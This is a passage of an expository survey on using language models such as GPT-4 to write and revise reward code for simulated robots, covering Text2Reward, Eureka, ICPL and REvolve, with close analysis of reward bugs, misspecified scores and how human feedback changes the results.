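Xie and colleagues suggest that people with no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning could use the system, but someone without that knowledge would be unlikely to ask for a denser reward. The second revision contains a bonus of 3 for letting go of the cube, but the bonus appears to be in a branch that runs only while the gripper holds the cube, so no rollout could earn it. The policy still learned to let go because of other lines in the reward code, so a person watching the video would not have suspected a fault.

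The same kind of feedback led to much less improvement in code that GPT-4 first wrote without an example. Comments seem to help when the code is already close to working, but the evidence is thin, with three code samples for each version. Xie and colleagues also did not compare commenting with asking GPT-4 for another draft, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

The other feedback experiment used the instruction "control the Ant to lie down". The trained Ant lay down, but not the way up the user wanted, and the user commented that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up". New reward code and a new policy corrected this. Text2Reward reports a 98 per cent success rate for the same task without feedback, which suggests that the judges had accepted either position.

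Of the two comments, only the one about the Ant corrected a misspecified reward. The user wanted something that the instruction did not contain, so more training on the first reward would not have revealed it, and even a better language model could not have been sure of guessing it. On Stack Cube, the instruction and the reward already contained the objective, and the comment helped the robot learn it.

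### The cabinet door

In Open Cabinet Door, a mobile robot has to pull open a cabinet door. Policies trained on GPT-4's few-shot code learned faster than those trained on the expert code. Xie and colleagues compared the two programs and found that GPT-4 had left out the expert code's last stage, which penalises the door's movement and gives an extra point once the door is nearly still. They explain that the omission made the task simpler to learn and that the robot finished it "in a slightly different manner".

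According to the ManiSkill2 documentation from Hao Su Lab, the robot succeeds only if the door is at least 90 per cent open and static. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), a later paper on generated rewards, also includes both conditions in its score for this task. But the instruction that Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 left out the second condition. It said only that the task is finished when the door's position is past the target, and GPT-4 followed it.

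The few-shot code therefore gives the same reward per step for a door at rest and a door still swinging, as long as both are past the target. It also gives more reward at every step for an open door than for a closed one, so a robot that flings the door open and keeps it moving can get more total reward than one that opens it a little later and brings it to rest. The benchmark counts only the second as a success, so the reward is misspecified by the definition used so far.

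Whether the robot also learned a different task depends on how Xie and colleagues counted success. They probably applied the stillness condition, since they report using the benchmark's default settings, which include it. If so, the successful policies did bring the door to rest, presumably because friction stopped it without any help from the reward. The generated code was then a better reward for training than the expert's, even though it described the task less accurately. The expert's final stage would have been unnecessary in this simulator, but it might matter with a looser hinge. If the stillness condition was not applied, the comparison with the expert code is unfair, since the two policies were solving different problems.

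The zero-shot code has the opposite fault, though the researchers report that it did even better. It gives 1 point whenever the door is still, even if the door is shut and the robot has not touched it. An open, still door earns slightly more than a closed one, so the code ranks the final outcomes correctly, but the robot has to give up the point for stillness while it moves the door. This did not prevent learning. In both cases, the researchers could tell from the benchmark's own success check that an imperfect reward had produced a useful policy.

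### What a comment can correct

A comment can give information that a choice between two clips can't. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door, which may damage the furniture. The user can tell the robot to use the handle even if no video has shown it doing so. With comparisons, the robot would have to try the handle by chance before anyone could prefer that behavior.

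But users who comment on a video, like those who compare videos, can judge only what the camera shows, so they would miss excessive force on a hinge. A short video also shows only a few rollouts. If the robot drops the cube once in 50 attempts, a user who watches three of them has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it. And if the door happens to come to rest by itself, the user won't see that the reward code doesn't require it to. A user who read the code would find this omission but wouldn't learn how often the robot drops the cube.

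The language model must also interpret the comment correctly. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, tested this with annotators hired through the freelance platform Upwork, who could ask for anything. Their requests came in sequences of two to four, and later ones could change the goal entirely. A typical one was "no, get it to the center", which makes sense only to someone who knows what "it" is and what the robot did last time. ROSETTA first has a language model rewrite the comment as an explicit request, using images of the last run and the earlier comments. Another step plans the reward in stages, and then a model writes the code. The system trains up to three versions of the reward, and the annotator picks the best video.

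Over 116 requests, the policies had an average success rate of 87 per cent, and annotators were satisfied in 86 per cent of cases. Satisfaction was higher than with Text2Reward for every kind of request except corrections of the current behaviour, which Text2Reward was designed to handle. Each method received only one round of feedback in the comparison, which put systems designed for several rounds at a disadvantage.

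Srivastava and colleagues also tried leaving out the step that rewrites the comment. The resulting policies often had high success rates but did worse at what the annotator had asked. They attribute this to the model making only small changes to the previous reward, which was already easy to learn. Here the success rate measured whether a policy reached the goal in the generated code, which it can do perfectly even when the model has misunderstood the annotator, so they asked the annotators separately whether they were satisfied.

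### Rewards built from progress

Later systems have made the stages of a task more explicit. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o divide a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object, grasping it and carrying it to the goal. It then writes a function Φ(s) that measures overall progress in state s. A robot halfway through the third subtask, for example, has a progress of 2.5. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is

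γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ meets the success condition.

The first part is potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential. A badly written progress function can therefore slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, because that depends only on the success condition. Text2Reward lacks this guarantee because GPT-4 writes the whole reward.

One of the printed progress functions contains the kind of mistake that potential-based shaping protects against. In a task where the robot carries an object to a goal, progress rises to nearly 3 as the object approaches, and then the code sets it to 1 on completion. If progress itself were the reward, the robot would earn almost 3 per step for holding the object just short of the goal and only 1 per step after finishing. With potential-based shaping and γ = 0.99, the robot loses about 2 points once when it finishes and 0.01 per step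 after that, while hovering loses it 0.03 per step. Over a long run, both add up to a discounted loss of about 3, so the success bonus makes finishing the better choice.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on progress alone. The reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell, which is the pattern of reward hacking. They attribute the pattern to failed runs that earned a high reward. The faulty progress function would produce such runs, though they do not say whether it was the cause.

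The full method did better than Text2Reward on nearly all of 15 tasks from MetaWorld and a newer version of ManiSkill. On two of the hardest, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. For seven tasks, though not these two, the researchers reused reward code published with Text2Reward in 2023, so an older language model may explain part of the difference there. The full method also tells the policy which subtask it is in, but it still did better than Text2Reward when this information was removed. The comparison used Text2Reward's code as first written, before any revision based on people's comments.

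The guarantee depends on how good the success condition is, and in these experiments the condition came from the benchmark. For the cabinet door, a bonus tied to that condition would require the door to be still, however GPT-4's code rewarded progress. But the simulator had no success condition for the Ant lying down, and the person didn't think to say which way up it should be until they saw the video.

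## Eureka: reward code searched for against a fixed score

Text2Reward revises reward code after a person watches the robot and comments on its behavior. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaces that person with a score. GPT-4 writes many versions of a reward function, a policy trains on each one, and a program scores how well each policy does the task. GPT-4 then revises the best version. The search can try hundreds of rewards without supervision, far more than anyone could comment on. But the score is now a proxy for the intended objective, and nothing in the loop checks whether the two match.

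### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues use a definition by Singh, Lewis and Barto, who distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges the result. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M, which consists of the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change the state (here a simulator)
- a space of reward functions (here the programs GPT-4 could write)
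- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns the policy A(R) trained on it in M
- a fitness score F, which gives every policy a number.

The goal is to find the R that makes F(A(R)) as large as possible.

If F is the share of the toy cart's rollouts that succeed, R could be any function that gets the cart to square 4, even one that never refers to that square. The winning reward only has to lead this particular learning algorithm to a policy that scores well on F, and doesn't have to rank all behaviours as F does.

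The designer can get the score F for any policy. Training on F directly is possible but often slow, because F is usually sparse. On 20 of the 29 tasks that Ma and colleagues used, F measures only whether the policy succeeds.

### The search

GPT-4 receives a short task description, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes, without any existing reward code. The prompt contains no worked example or list of the usual reward terms, both of which Text2Reward's prompt could include.

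GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one policy on each working reward function, and F is used to score the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a report on its training, and writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, trying up to 400 reward functions for each task.

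The training report, called reward reflection, is included because F shows how well a policy did but not why. Each reward function has to return its separate terms as well as their total. The system records the average value of every term, and of F, at regular points during training. The prompt tells GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes, and to shrink any term that is much larger than the others.

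When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the values of F, without the report on individual reward terms, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with larger losses on the more complex robots. The report is most useful for finding terms that the agent fails to learn from. It cannot show whether a term the agent has learned well rewards the wrong thing.

### A printed revision

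In one task, a simulated robot hand turns an object to a target orientation and then receives a new target. F counts how many targets in a row the hand reaches. GPT-4's first reward had a single term, exp(−20d), where d measures how far the object is from the target orientation. During training, this term rose quickly from 0.03 to about 0.3 and then barely changed, while F climbed to 9.29.

GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and proposed adding a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. Whenever the object's angular speed v is above 5, the new code subtracts

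exp(−10(v − 5)).

This penalty is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and 0.00005 at 6. It is largest just above the threshold and almost vanishes at higher speeds, so it penalizes a violent spin less than a moderate one. This is the opposite of GPT-4's stated purpose for the code. The same mistake appears in another reward that Ma and colleagues print to illustrate how GPT-4 edits code.

The score nevertheless rose to 10.43. Each candidate had only one training run, so the gain may be luck. But F has no term for speed, and spinning faster may help the hand reach more targets in the time available. F therefore gave the loop no basis for rejecting the faulty penalty, though a person reading the code could have spotted it.

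### Results on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks covered ten simulated robots. Nine of the tasks were standard tests such as balancing a pole, flying a quadcopter and running, and the other 20 required two robot hands to work together. Eureka's reward functions were compared with the ones that came with the benchmarks, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. PPO's settings had been tuned for these human rewards, which put Eureka at a slight disadvantage.

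Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83 per cent of tasks. That is 24 of 29, which matches their count of tasks where it did better or about equally well. The average normalised improvement was 52 per cent. The normalised score is

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each term is the value of F after training on that reward, and "sparse" means training on F itself. If training on F gives a success rate of 0.2, the human reward 0.6 and Eureka's reward 0.8, the normalised score is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, an improvement of 50 per cent. A few tasks had extreme scores, so the average counts anything above 3 as 3 and anything below 0 as 0.

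Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first drafts, so revision helped beyond giving GPT-4 more attempts. The feedback experiments with Text2Reward did not include this comparison. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then used the same reward to learn to follow a fixed sequence of orientations. Without the first stage, it could not complete a single cycle.

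These results are good evidence that the search finds rewards with high F, often higher than experts achieve.

### Rewards unlike the human ones

Ma and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4 was merely rewriting familiar human rewards. For the nine standard tasks, they computed the human reward and Eureka's reward at every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but led to better policies. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, and a few of the successful rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that Eureka can discover design principles that conflict with human intuition.

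A reward can correlate weakly with the human reward without being misspecified, because the correlation compares rewards step by step, whereas misspecification concerns the ranking of behaviours. Potential-based shaping, for example, can change the reward at every step without changing the ranking of policies. The human rewards are also proxies, so a reward that differs from them may be closer to the objective or further from it. A high F does not prove that a reward is well specified, because it measures only the policy that training happened to produce.

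One of the negatively correlated rewards, for the hand that turns an object, looks more like a lucky mistake than a new principle. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers (a quaternion), and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. A standard way to compare two orientations is to multiply their numbers pairwise and add the products. The sum is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. In Eureka's code, the rotation term is 1 when the sum is either 1 or 0, and about 1.65 when it is −1. An object half a turn off can therefore get the same reward as one exactly on target. The policy still scored 45 per cent above the human baseline on the normalised scale, probably because the reward is highest at −1, which is also a correct orientation. The hand may have learned to turn the object the long way round.

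Another such reward, for a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer, includes the term exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. At x = 0.39, the threshold for success under F, this term is about 2,440, while the terms for approaching and grasping the handle are worth at most 1 each. The reward provides almost no incentive to use the handle properly, and F does not require it.

### What the score leaves out

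One of the two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. F counts a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Policies trained with the human-written reward succeeded 11 per cent of the time. When the search started from that reward, GPT-4 gave much more weight to bringing the spout close to the bucket, and success rose to 91 per cent. Neither reward measures the water or the tilt of the kettle, and a policy that held the kettle upright with its spout beside the bucket would have earned the same score.

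Sometimes F contradicts the instruction. In DoorOpenInward, the description given to GPT-4 asks for an open door to be closed, but F counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means the doors are open. If one candidate reward trained a policy to close the doors and another trained a policy to open them, the loop would keep the second. The mistake may well be in the description, but the loop would follow F either way.

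The loop can correct the reward code only relative to the fixed score, F. A candidate that makes the robot stand still scores poorly. If F omits something people want, a candidate that neglects it is not penalized, and one that gains speed or accuracy by neglecting it scores higher. GPT-4 does not see how F is calculated, so it cannot easily write code to exploit it on purpose. But with up to 400 candidates, some may exploit a gap in F by accident, and the search selects for them.

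*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested how well such scores agree with human judgement. Two of its authors watched policies trained on rewards from several systems of this kind and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks for a robot arm, but only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots assist patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where humanoid robots walk, crawl and handle objects.

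Low agreement does not always mean the score is wrong, because people can't see force or judge speed accurately from a video, so the study also tested the score more directly. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, which earned about as much. This showed that the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the policies' training.

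In another case, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on Assistax's separate reward for patients' preferences. The study had only two raters, too few to estimate how often such failures occur, but this case shows that a high-scoring policy can still cause serious harm.

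### Human comments and human starting points

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed score, F, may not fully match what people want, and that a score for something like a stable gait may be hard to write at all. Their score for a humanoid robot learning to run measured only forward progress. They therefore ran a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replaced the automatic training report and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

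The first policy moved in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck. The person commented on its posture, and the third policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then wrote a penalty for uneven use of the legs but dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked it to restore the torso penalty. This last comment was about the code, so the experiment does not show that someone who only watched the videos could have achieved the same result.

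The researchers then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 students who were not involved in the project. One showed a robot trained on the reward revised using comments, and the other showed a robot trained on the best reward from the ordinary search. The robot trained on the revised reward had a steadier gait but ran a little slower. A large majority of the students preferred it, even though the other robot scored higher on F. But the students judged only one pair of robots, and only by how they looked.

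People can also supply the starting reward. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first draft with a human-written reward, then ran the search as usual. On all the two-handed tasks they selected, the resulting reward did better than both the human reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. Even poor human rewards helped. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter, such as the distance from hand to kettle, but are less good at combining them. The search still selected rewards by F, so the starting reward could help the search without changing its objective.

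### How experts design rewards

Eureka automates the trial and error that people already use to design rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty to examine how this process affects rewards.

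Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score.

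The ranking of the rewards depended heavily on the learning settings. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlations between the rankings for each pair of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average total of 232,055 points over training with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it works well in the settings its designer tried but worse than an alternative across a wider range of settings.

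Eureka selects its rewards using one algorithm with fixed settings for each task, so its rewards may be overfitted too. The reward design problem asks for the best reward for a given algorithm, so by that definition this is not a failure. The risk comes when someone reuses the reward code with a stronger algorithm, which may find loopholes the first one missed. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka in a second simulator, where it again beat the human reward for a running humanoid. But Eureka searched for a new reward there, so this doesn't test whether an old one transfers.

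Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward and an algorithm for the same game. Of the 22 whose choices could be tested for overfitting, 15 had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tried and rejected another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Of all 30 participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

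The main cause was that people rated how good each state seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both. The policy that earned the most reward was then to stay at the water and drink forever, much as the bicycle earned reward by circling.

A search like Eureka's should do better on this kind of error. An agent that drinks forever never eats, so its true score would be close to zero and the loop would reject the reward. Eureka also tries hundreds of rewards, while the participants tried only about four each. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn, and Eureka does this by separating F from R. But Hungry Thirsty comes with a true score that everyone accepts, and Booth and colleagues note that writing such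 a score is often hard in itself.

### DrEureka and real robots

A policy that scores well in a simulator may fail on a real robot, where friction, weight and motor strength differ from the simulated values. The usual remedy, domain randomisation, varies these values during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. *DrEureka* (2024) uses a language model to design both the reward and these ranges.

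Its prompt for the reward also includes safety instructions. A score for speed alone does not penalize movements that could make a real robot fall or wear out its motors, and falls and wear do no damage in a simulator. The instructions can add these concerns to the reward, but only if the language model turns them into suitable terms.

On real four-legged robots, the resulting policies were 34 per cent faster and travelled 20 per cent farther than policies trained with a human-designed setup. A robot also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes, a task with no existing setup to copy. Testing on real robots is valuable because it exposes rewards that exploit errors in the simulator. But the comparison changed both the reward and the randomisation, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed, and the main measures were again speed and distance.

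### Doing without the score

Several successors try to remove the need for the fixed score F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's reliance on a human-engineered "oracle" the key limitation it aims to overcome. RDA (2026) asks a vision-language model to rate how far a policy has completed the task, based on frames from a rollout. A system for the racing game Gran Turismo uses a vision-language model to choose between policies, then collects human feedback on the chosen policy. REvolve converts people's preferences into Elo ratings, as *R²E* (2026) explains. In-Context Preference Learning also has people choose between videos.

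*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems, each given the same amount of policy training. REvolve did best overall, but in this comparison it used the benchmark's score instead of people's preferences. Most of the 30 design variations the researchers tested made no clear difference. Additional rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

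They then built two systems that differ only in how they choose between candidate rewards. ERA-S uses the benchmark's score, while ERA-U uses a vision-language model's ratings and has no access to the score. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across 21 tasks, so a search can apparently do well without F. But that ranking is based on the benchmark's scores, including those that reward hopping backwards.

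The vision-language model can miss things too. In the human study, it rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves. The same problem arose with a human judge, when the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object. ERA-U gives its judge simulator data as well as images, which can reveal speeds or forces that a camera misses. Someone still has to make sure the data include whatever matters, such as the force on a patient's arm.

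## In-Context Preference Learning: reward code revised from choices between videos

Eureka needs a program that scores each policy, and for some goals nobody can write one. In *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning), Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Language to Rewards) use a person's choices between videos instead. A language model writes the reward code, and the person only picks the best and worst of six videos. The method is "in-context" because these choices go into the language model's prompt for the next round. A Bradley-Terry approach would use them to train a reward network.

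### One round of choices

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and of what the agent can observe and do. It writes reward functions until six of them run without errors. PPO trains a policy on each one. A person then watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst.

The next prompt contains the two reward functions behind those videos, labelled as a good and a bad example, with the values their individual terms took during training. It also contains a history of earlier rounds, with the term values for each round's preferred function and a description, written by a second language model, of what changed from one preferred function to the next. The prompt includes an instruction for GPT-4 to build on the good example and not on the bad one. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five preferred videos.

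To compare this with other methods, Yu and colleagues count each comparison between two videos as one preference query. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes K − 2. Over N rounds this makes N(2K − 3), and choosing among the N winners at the end takes another N − 1. The total is

N(2K − 3) + N − 1 = (K − 1) × 2N − 1.

With K = 6 and N = 5, this is 5 × 10 − 1, or 49.

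The choices between videos provide very little information. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so one round provides at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Five rounds provide at most about 25 bits, roughly as much as three characters of text. Everything else in the reward has to come from the task description, the training records and what GPT-4 learned in its own training.

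The queries are also slow to prepare, since each round requires training six new policies. In the experiments with volunteers, one full run took two to three days.

### Simulated choices

In the first study, a program replaced the person. On nine simulated robot tasks that Ma and colleagues had used for Eureka, it chose the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores as the best and worst, without giving GPT-4 the scores.

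Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, three methods that train a reward model on comparisons. PrefPPO trains the policy with PPO. PEBBLE saves the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes. SURF also trains on pairs of rollouts that nobody has compared, labeling them with the reward model's prediction when that prediction has high confidence. These methods received between 49 and 15,000 comparisons per task.

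The table shows four of the nine tasks. In the first two, a four-legged robot and a humanoid have to run as fast as possible, and in the other two, a robot hand turns an object to one target orientation after another.

| Task | Best of PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, 49 queries | The same, 15,000 queries | GPT-4 without feedback | ICPL, 49 queries | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
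| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold. But GPT-4 without feedback, which wrote 30 reward functions per run, also beat the three older methods on all four tasks, even when they used 15,000 queries. Most of the saving therefore comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge rather than more efficient learning from preferences. The choices account for the difference between ICPL and GPT-4 without feedback, which is substantial for Ant and ShadowHand and small for the other two tasks.

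It is also unclear how much choosing a worst video helps. When the researchers removed the bad example, the history and the earlier term values from the prompt, the score fell to 8.21 on Humanoid but rose to 13.66 on ShadowHand. Scores varied widely between runs, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

The table reports each method's best result. Each ICPL run trained 30 policies, and the researchers did five runs per task, so ICPL's score is the highest among 150 policies, each measured at its best point in training. The three older methods apparently trained one policy per run, so their scores are the best of five. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five about 1.2. This advantage can't explain the difference between 0.32 and 13.23, but it favours ICPL where results are closer. Yu and colleagues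 acknowledge that they report the strongest candidate, and say ICPL's average across rounds is also higher than that of the older methods.

Eureka and GPT-4 without feedback also had 150 policies to choose from, so those comparisons are fairer. The researchers had Eureka write six working functions per round instead of the usual 16. ICPL's leads over Eureka on Ant and ShadowHand are about the size of the variation between runs, so the two are best seen as equal. They also work very similarly in this study, since both keep the reward function whose policy gets the highest benchmark score. The result suggests that GPT-4 can improve a reward function if it knows which policy scored higher, even without the score itself.

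But the simulated person ranks the videos by the benchmark's own score, and the study grades the policies by the same score. The study can therefore show that ICPL recovers a score from rankings, but not whether the score itself is misspecified.

### Human choices

Five volunteers then replaced the simulated person on five of the tasks. The next table shows how much better ICPL did than GPT-4 without feedback.

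| Task | Gain with simulated choices | Gain with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| ShadowHand | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Average, as reported | 27.4% | 18.4% |

The five human gains actually average 18.0 per cent, and the quadcopter task inflates even that figure. The quadcopter has to hover at a fixed point, and its score is minus its distance from that point. With human choices, the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.018. The drop is large as a percentage, but the distance was already tiny, and the change is much smaller than the variation between runs. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is 8.7 per cent with human choices and 21.1 per cent with simulated ones.

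The human study also used GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 used in the simulated study. The scores without feedback are identical in both studies, so they presumably come from the older model. Some of the gain in the human study may therefore be due to the better language model.

In an earlier version of the paper, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe how one volunteer judged videos of the running humanoid. The first six policies had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer could not see. The volunteer rejected the two robots that mostly spun around and judged the others by how quickly they ran out of the frame. Because the robots ran in slightly different directions, the one that scored 4.52 looked faster than the one that scored 5.94, so the volunteer chose it. The volunteer made better choices in later rounds, and by the fifth round the preferred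 policy scored 6.98.

The reward code behind these videos contains a mistake that choosing between videos was unlikely to correct. The code was supposed to penalise large forces, extreme joint angles and large actions, but GPT-4o wrote each penalty as exp(−x), which is close to 1 when x is small and close to 0 when x is large. The code subtracts this value, so the robot loses reward for moving gently. The terms are worth only a few hundredths of a point per step, which is probably why they did no visible harm. The mistake remained through all five rounds, and a change in the second round that was intended to strengthen the penalties made them even smaller.

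### The task that people could not judge

Yu and colleagues left four of the nine tasks out of the human study. Three were so easy that GPT-4 solved them without feedback. The researchers excluded the fourth, Anymal, because people would have struggled to tell from a video whether its four-legged robot was following randomly chosen commands for speed and direction.

In the simulated study, ICPL did almost perfectly on this task because the program that made the choices could read the robot's speed. The reported human gain covers only tasks where a video shows roughly what matters, so it doesn't measure how ICPL performs on other tasks. Someone using ICPL for a new task might not realise that the video is inadequate. They would probably pick the robot with the smoothest gait, and the prompt would present that choice as evidence of which reward function better made the robot obey. This is the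 same problem as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

A better display can help people choose between videos. In the tasks where a hand turns an object, the video showed the target orientation next to the object, so volunteers could judge success by how often the target changed. Yu and colleagues also suggest combining human choices with partial measurements, which would suit a task like Anymal.

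### The leg-lift jump

The last experiment used a task without a benchmark score, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". The most common result was what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump. The robot lifts one leg to raise its centre of mass, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the first leg to stay in the air longer. The robot does leave the ground, but people don't normally jump that way.

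The jump instruction included the words "like a real human", whereas the Ant instruction did not specify which way up the Ant should lie. But none of the quantities available to the reward code measures how human a jump is. Yu and colleagues report that when they selected leg-lift jumps as good examples, later rounds improved little and never produced a more human jump. A fitness score based on height off the ground would have selected the leg-lift jumps.

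In the first round, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

To test the result, the researchers also had GPT-4o write 180 reward functions without feedback, and a volunteer picked the best video from these. Another 20 volunteers compared that video with ICPL's, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If the volunteers had no real preference, a majority that large would occur by chance about once in 800 tries. This is good evidence that the human feedback improved the result more than extra attempts alone did. But the test compared only one pair of videos, so it doesn't show how often ICPL produces a human-like jump.

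Judging by the printed reward code, the choices changed the robot's behaviour more than they changed the stated objective. The first reward function has four terms. One is exp(u/τ), where u is how far the torso rises in a step and τ is a constant. The others reward the robot for staying in place, for low contact forces on its feet, and for keeping its knees and ankles near their neutral position. The sixth-round function has the same four terms, mostly with different constants. For example, τ fell from 0.1 to 0.03, so rising 0.03 in one step earns 2.72 instead of 1.35.

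This encourages a faster take-off, but nothing in the code rewards the robot for using both legs together, and the last term rewards it for *not* bending them. Training on this reward produced the human-like jump, though the reward doesn't describe it. Someone who reused the code with another algorithm or robot might well get the leg-lift jump again. Yu and colleagues argue that feedback reshapes the reward "toward a richer objective". That fits one of their running examples, where the fifth round added a term for staying upright, but not the jump.

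The volunteer could also choose an attempt with both legs only because at least one of the first six videos showed one. Yu and colleagues list this dependence on varied first drafts as a limitation and suggest letting people explain their choices.

### REvolve

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) combines choices with reasons, and uses many more of both. It keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the current best. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 new functions, either by changing one term of an existing function or by combining terms from two. Fitter functions are more likely to become parents. The population is split into groups, and a new function stays only if it is at least as fit as its group's average. A function that isn't yet the best can therefore survive and contribute a useful term later, whereas Eureka would discard it.

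The fitness comes from people. Ten evaluators per generation each compare 20 pairs of videos, which makes 1,400 comparisons in all, and each video lasts 30 to 40 seconds. An Elo rating then turns the results into a score for each policy. All policies start at 1,500. If policy A has rating a and policy B has rating b, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and A gains 32(1 − E) points if it wins. A win between equals is worth 16 points, and a win against a policy rated 100 points higher is worth about 20.

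Evaluators also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 receives these comments with the code. In one case, they approved of a car's lane keeping but not of its steering. GPT-4 then squared the measure of steering variation in the reward, which reduced the penalty for small corrections and increased it for jerky movements.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. New evaluators compared the best policy from each method, with these final ratings:

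| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with an automatic score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with an automatic score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both REvolve and Eureka on every task. REvolve with human feedback also got better automatic scores than the version that used those scores for selection, so people's judgements seem to have helped the search as well as changing its target. The results come from only two repetitions because training takes a lot of compute. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 processors.

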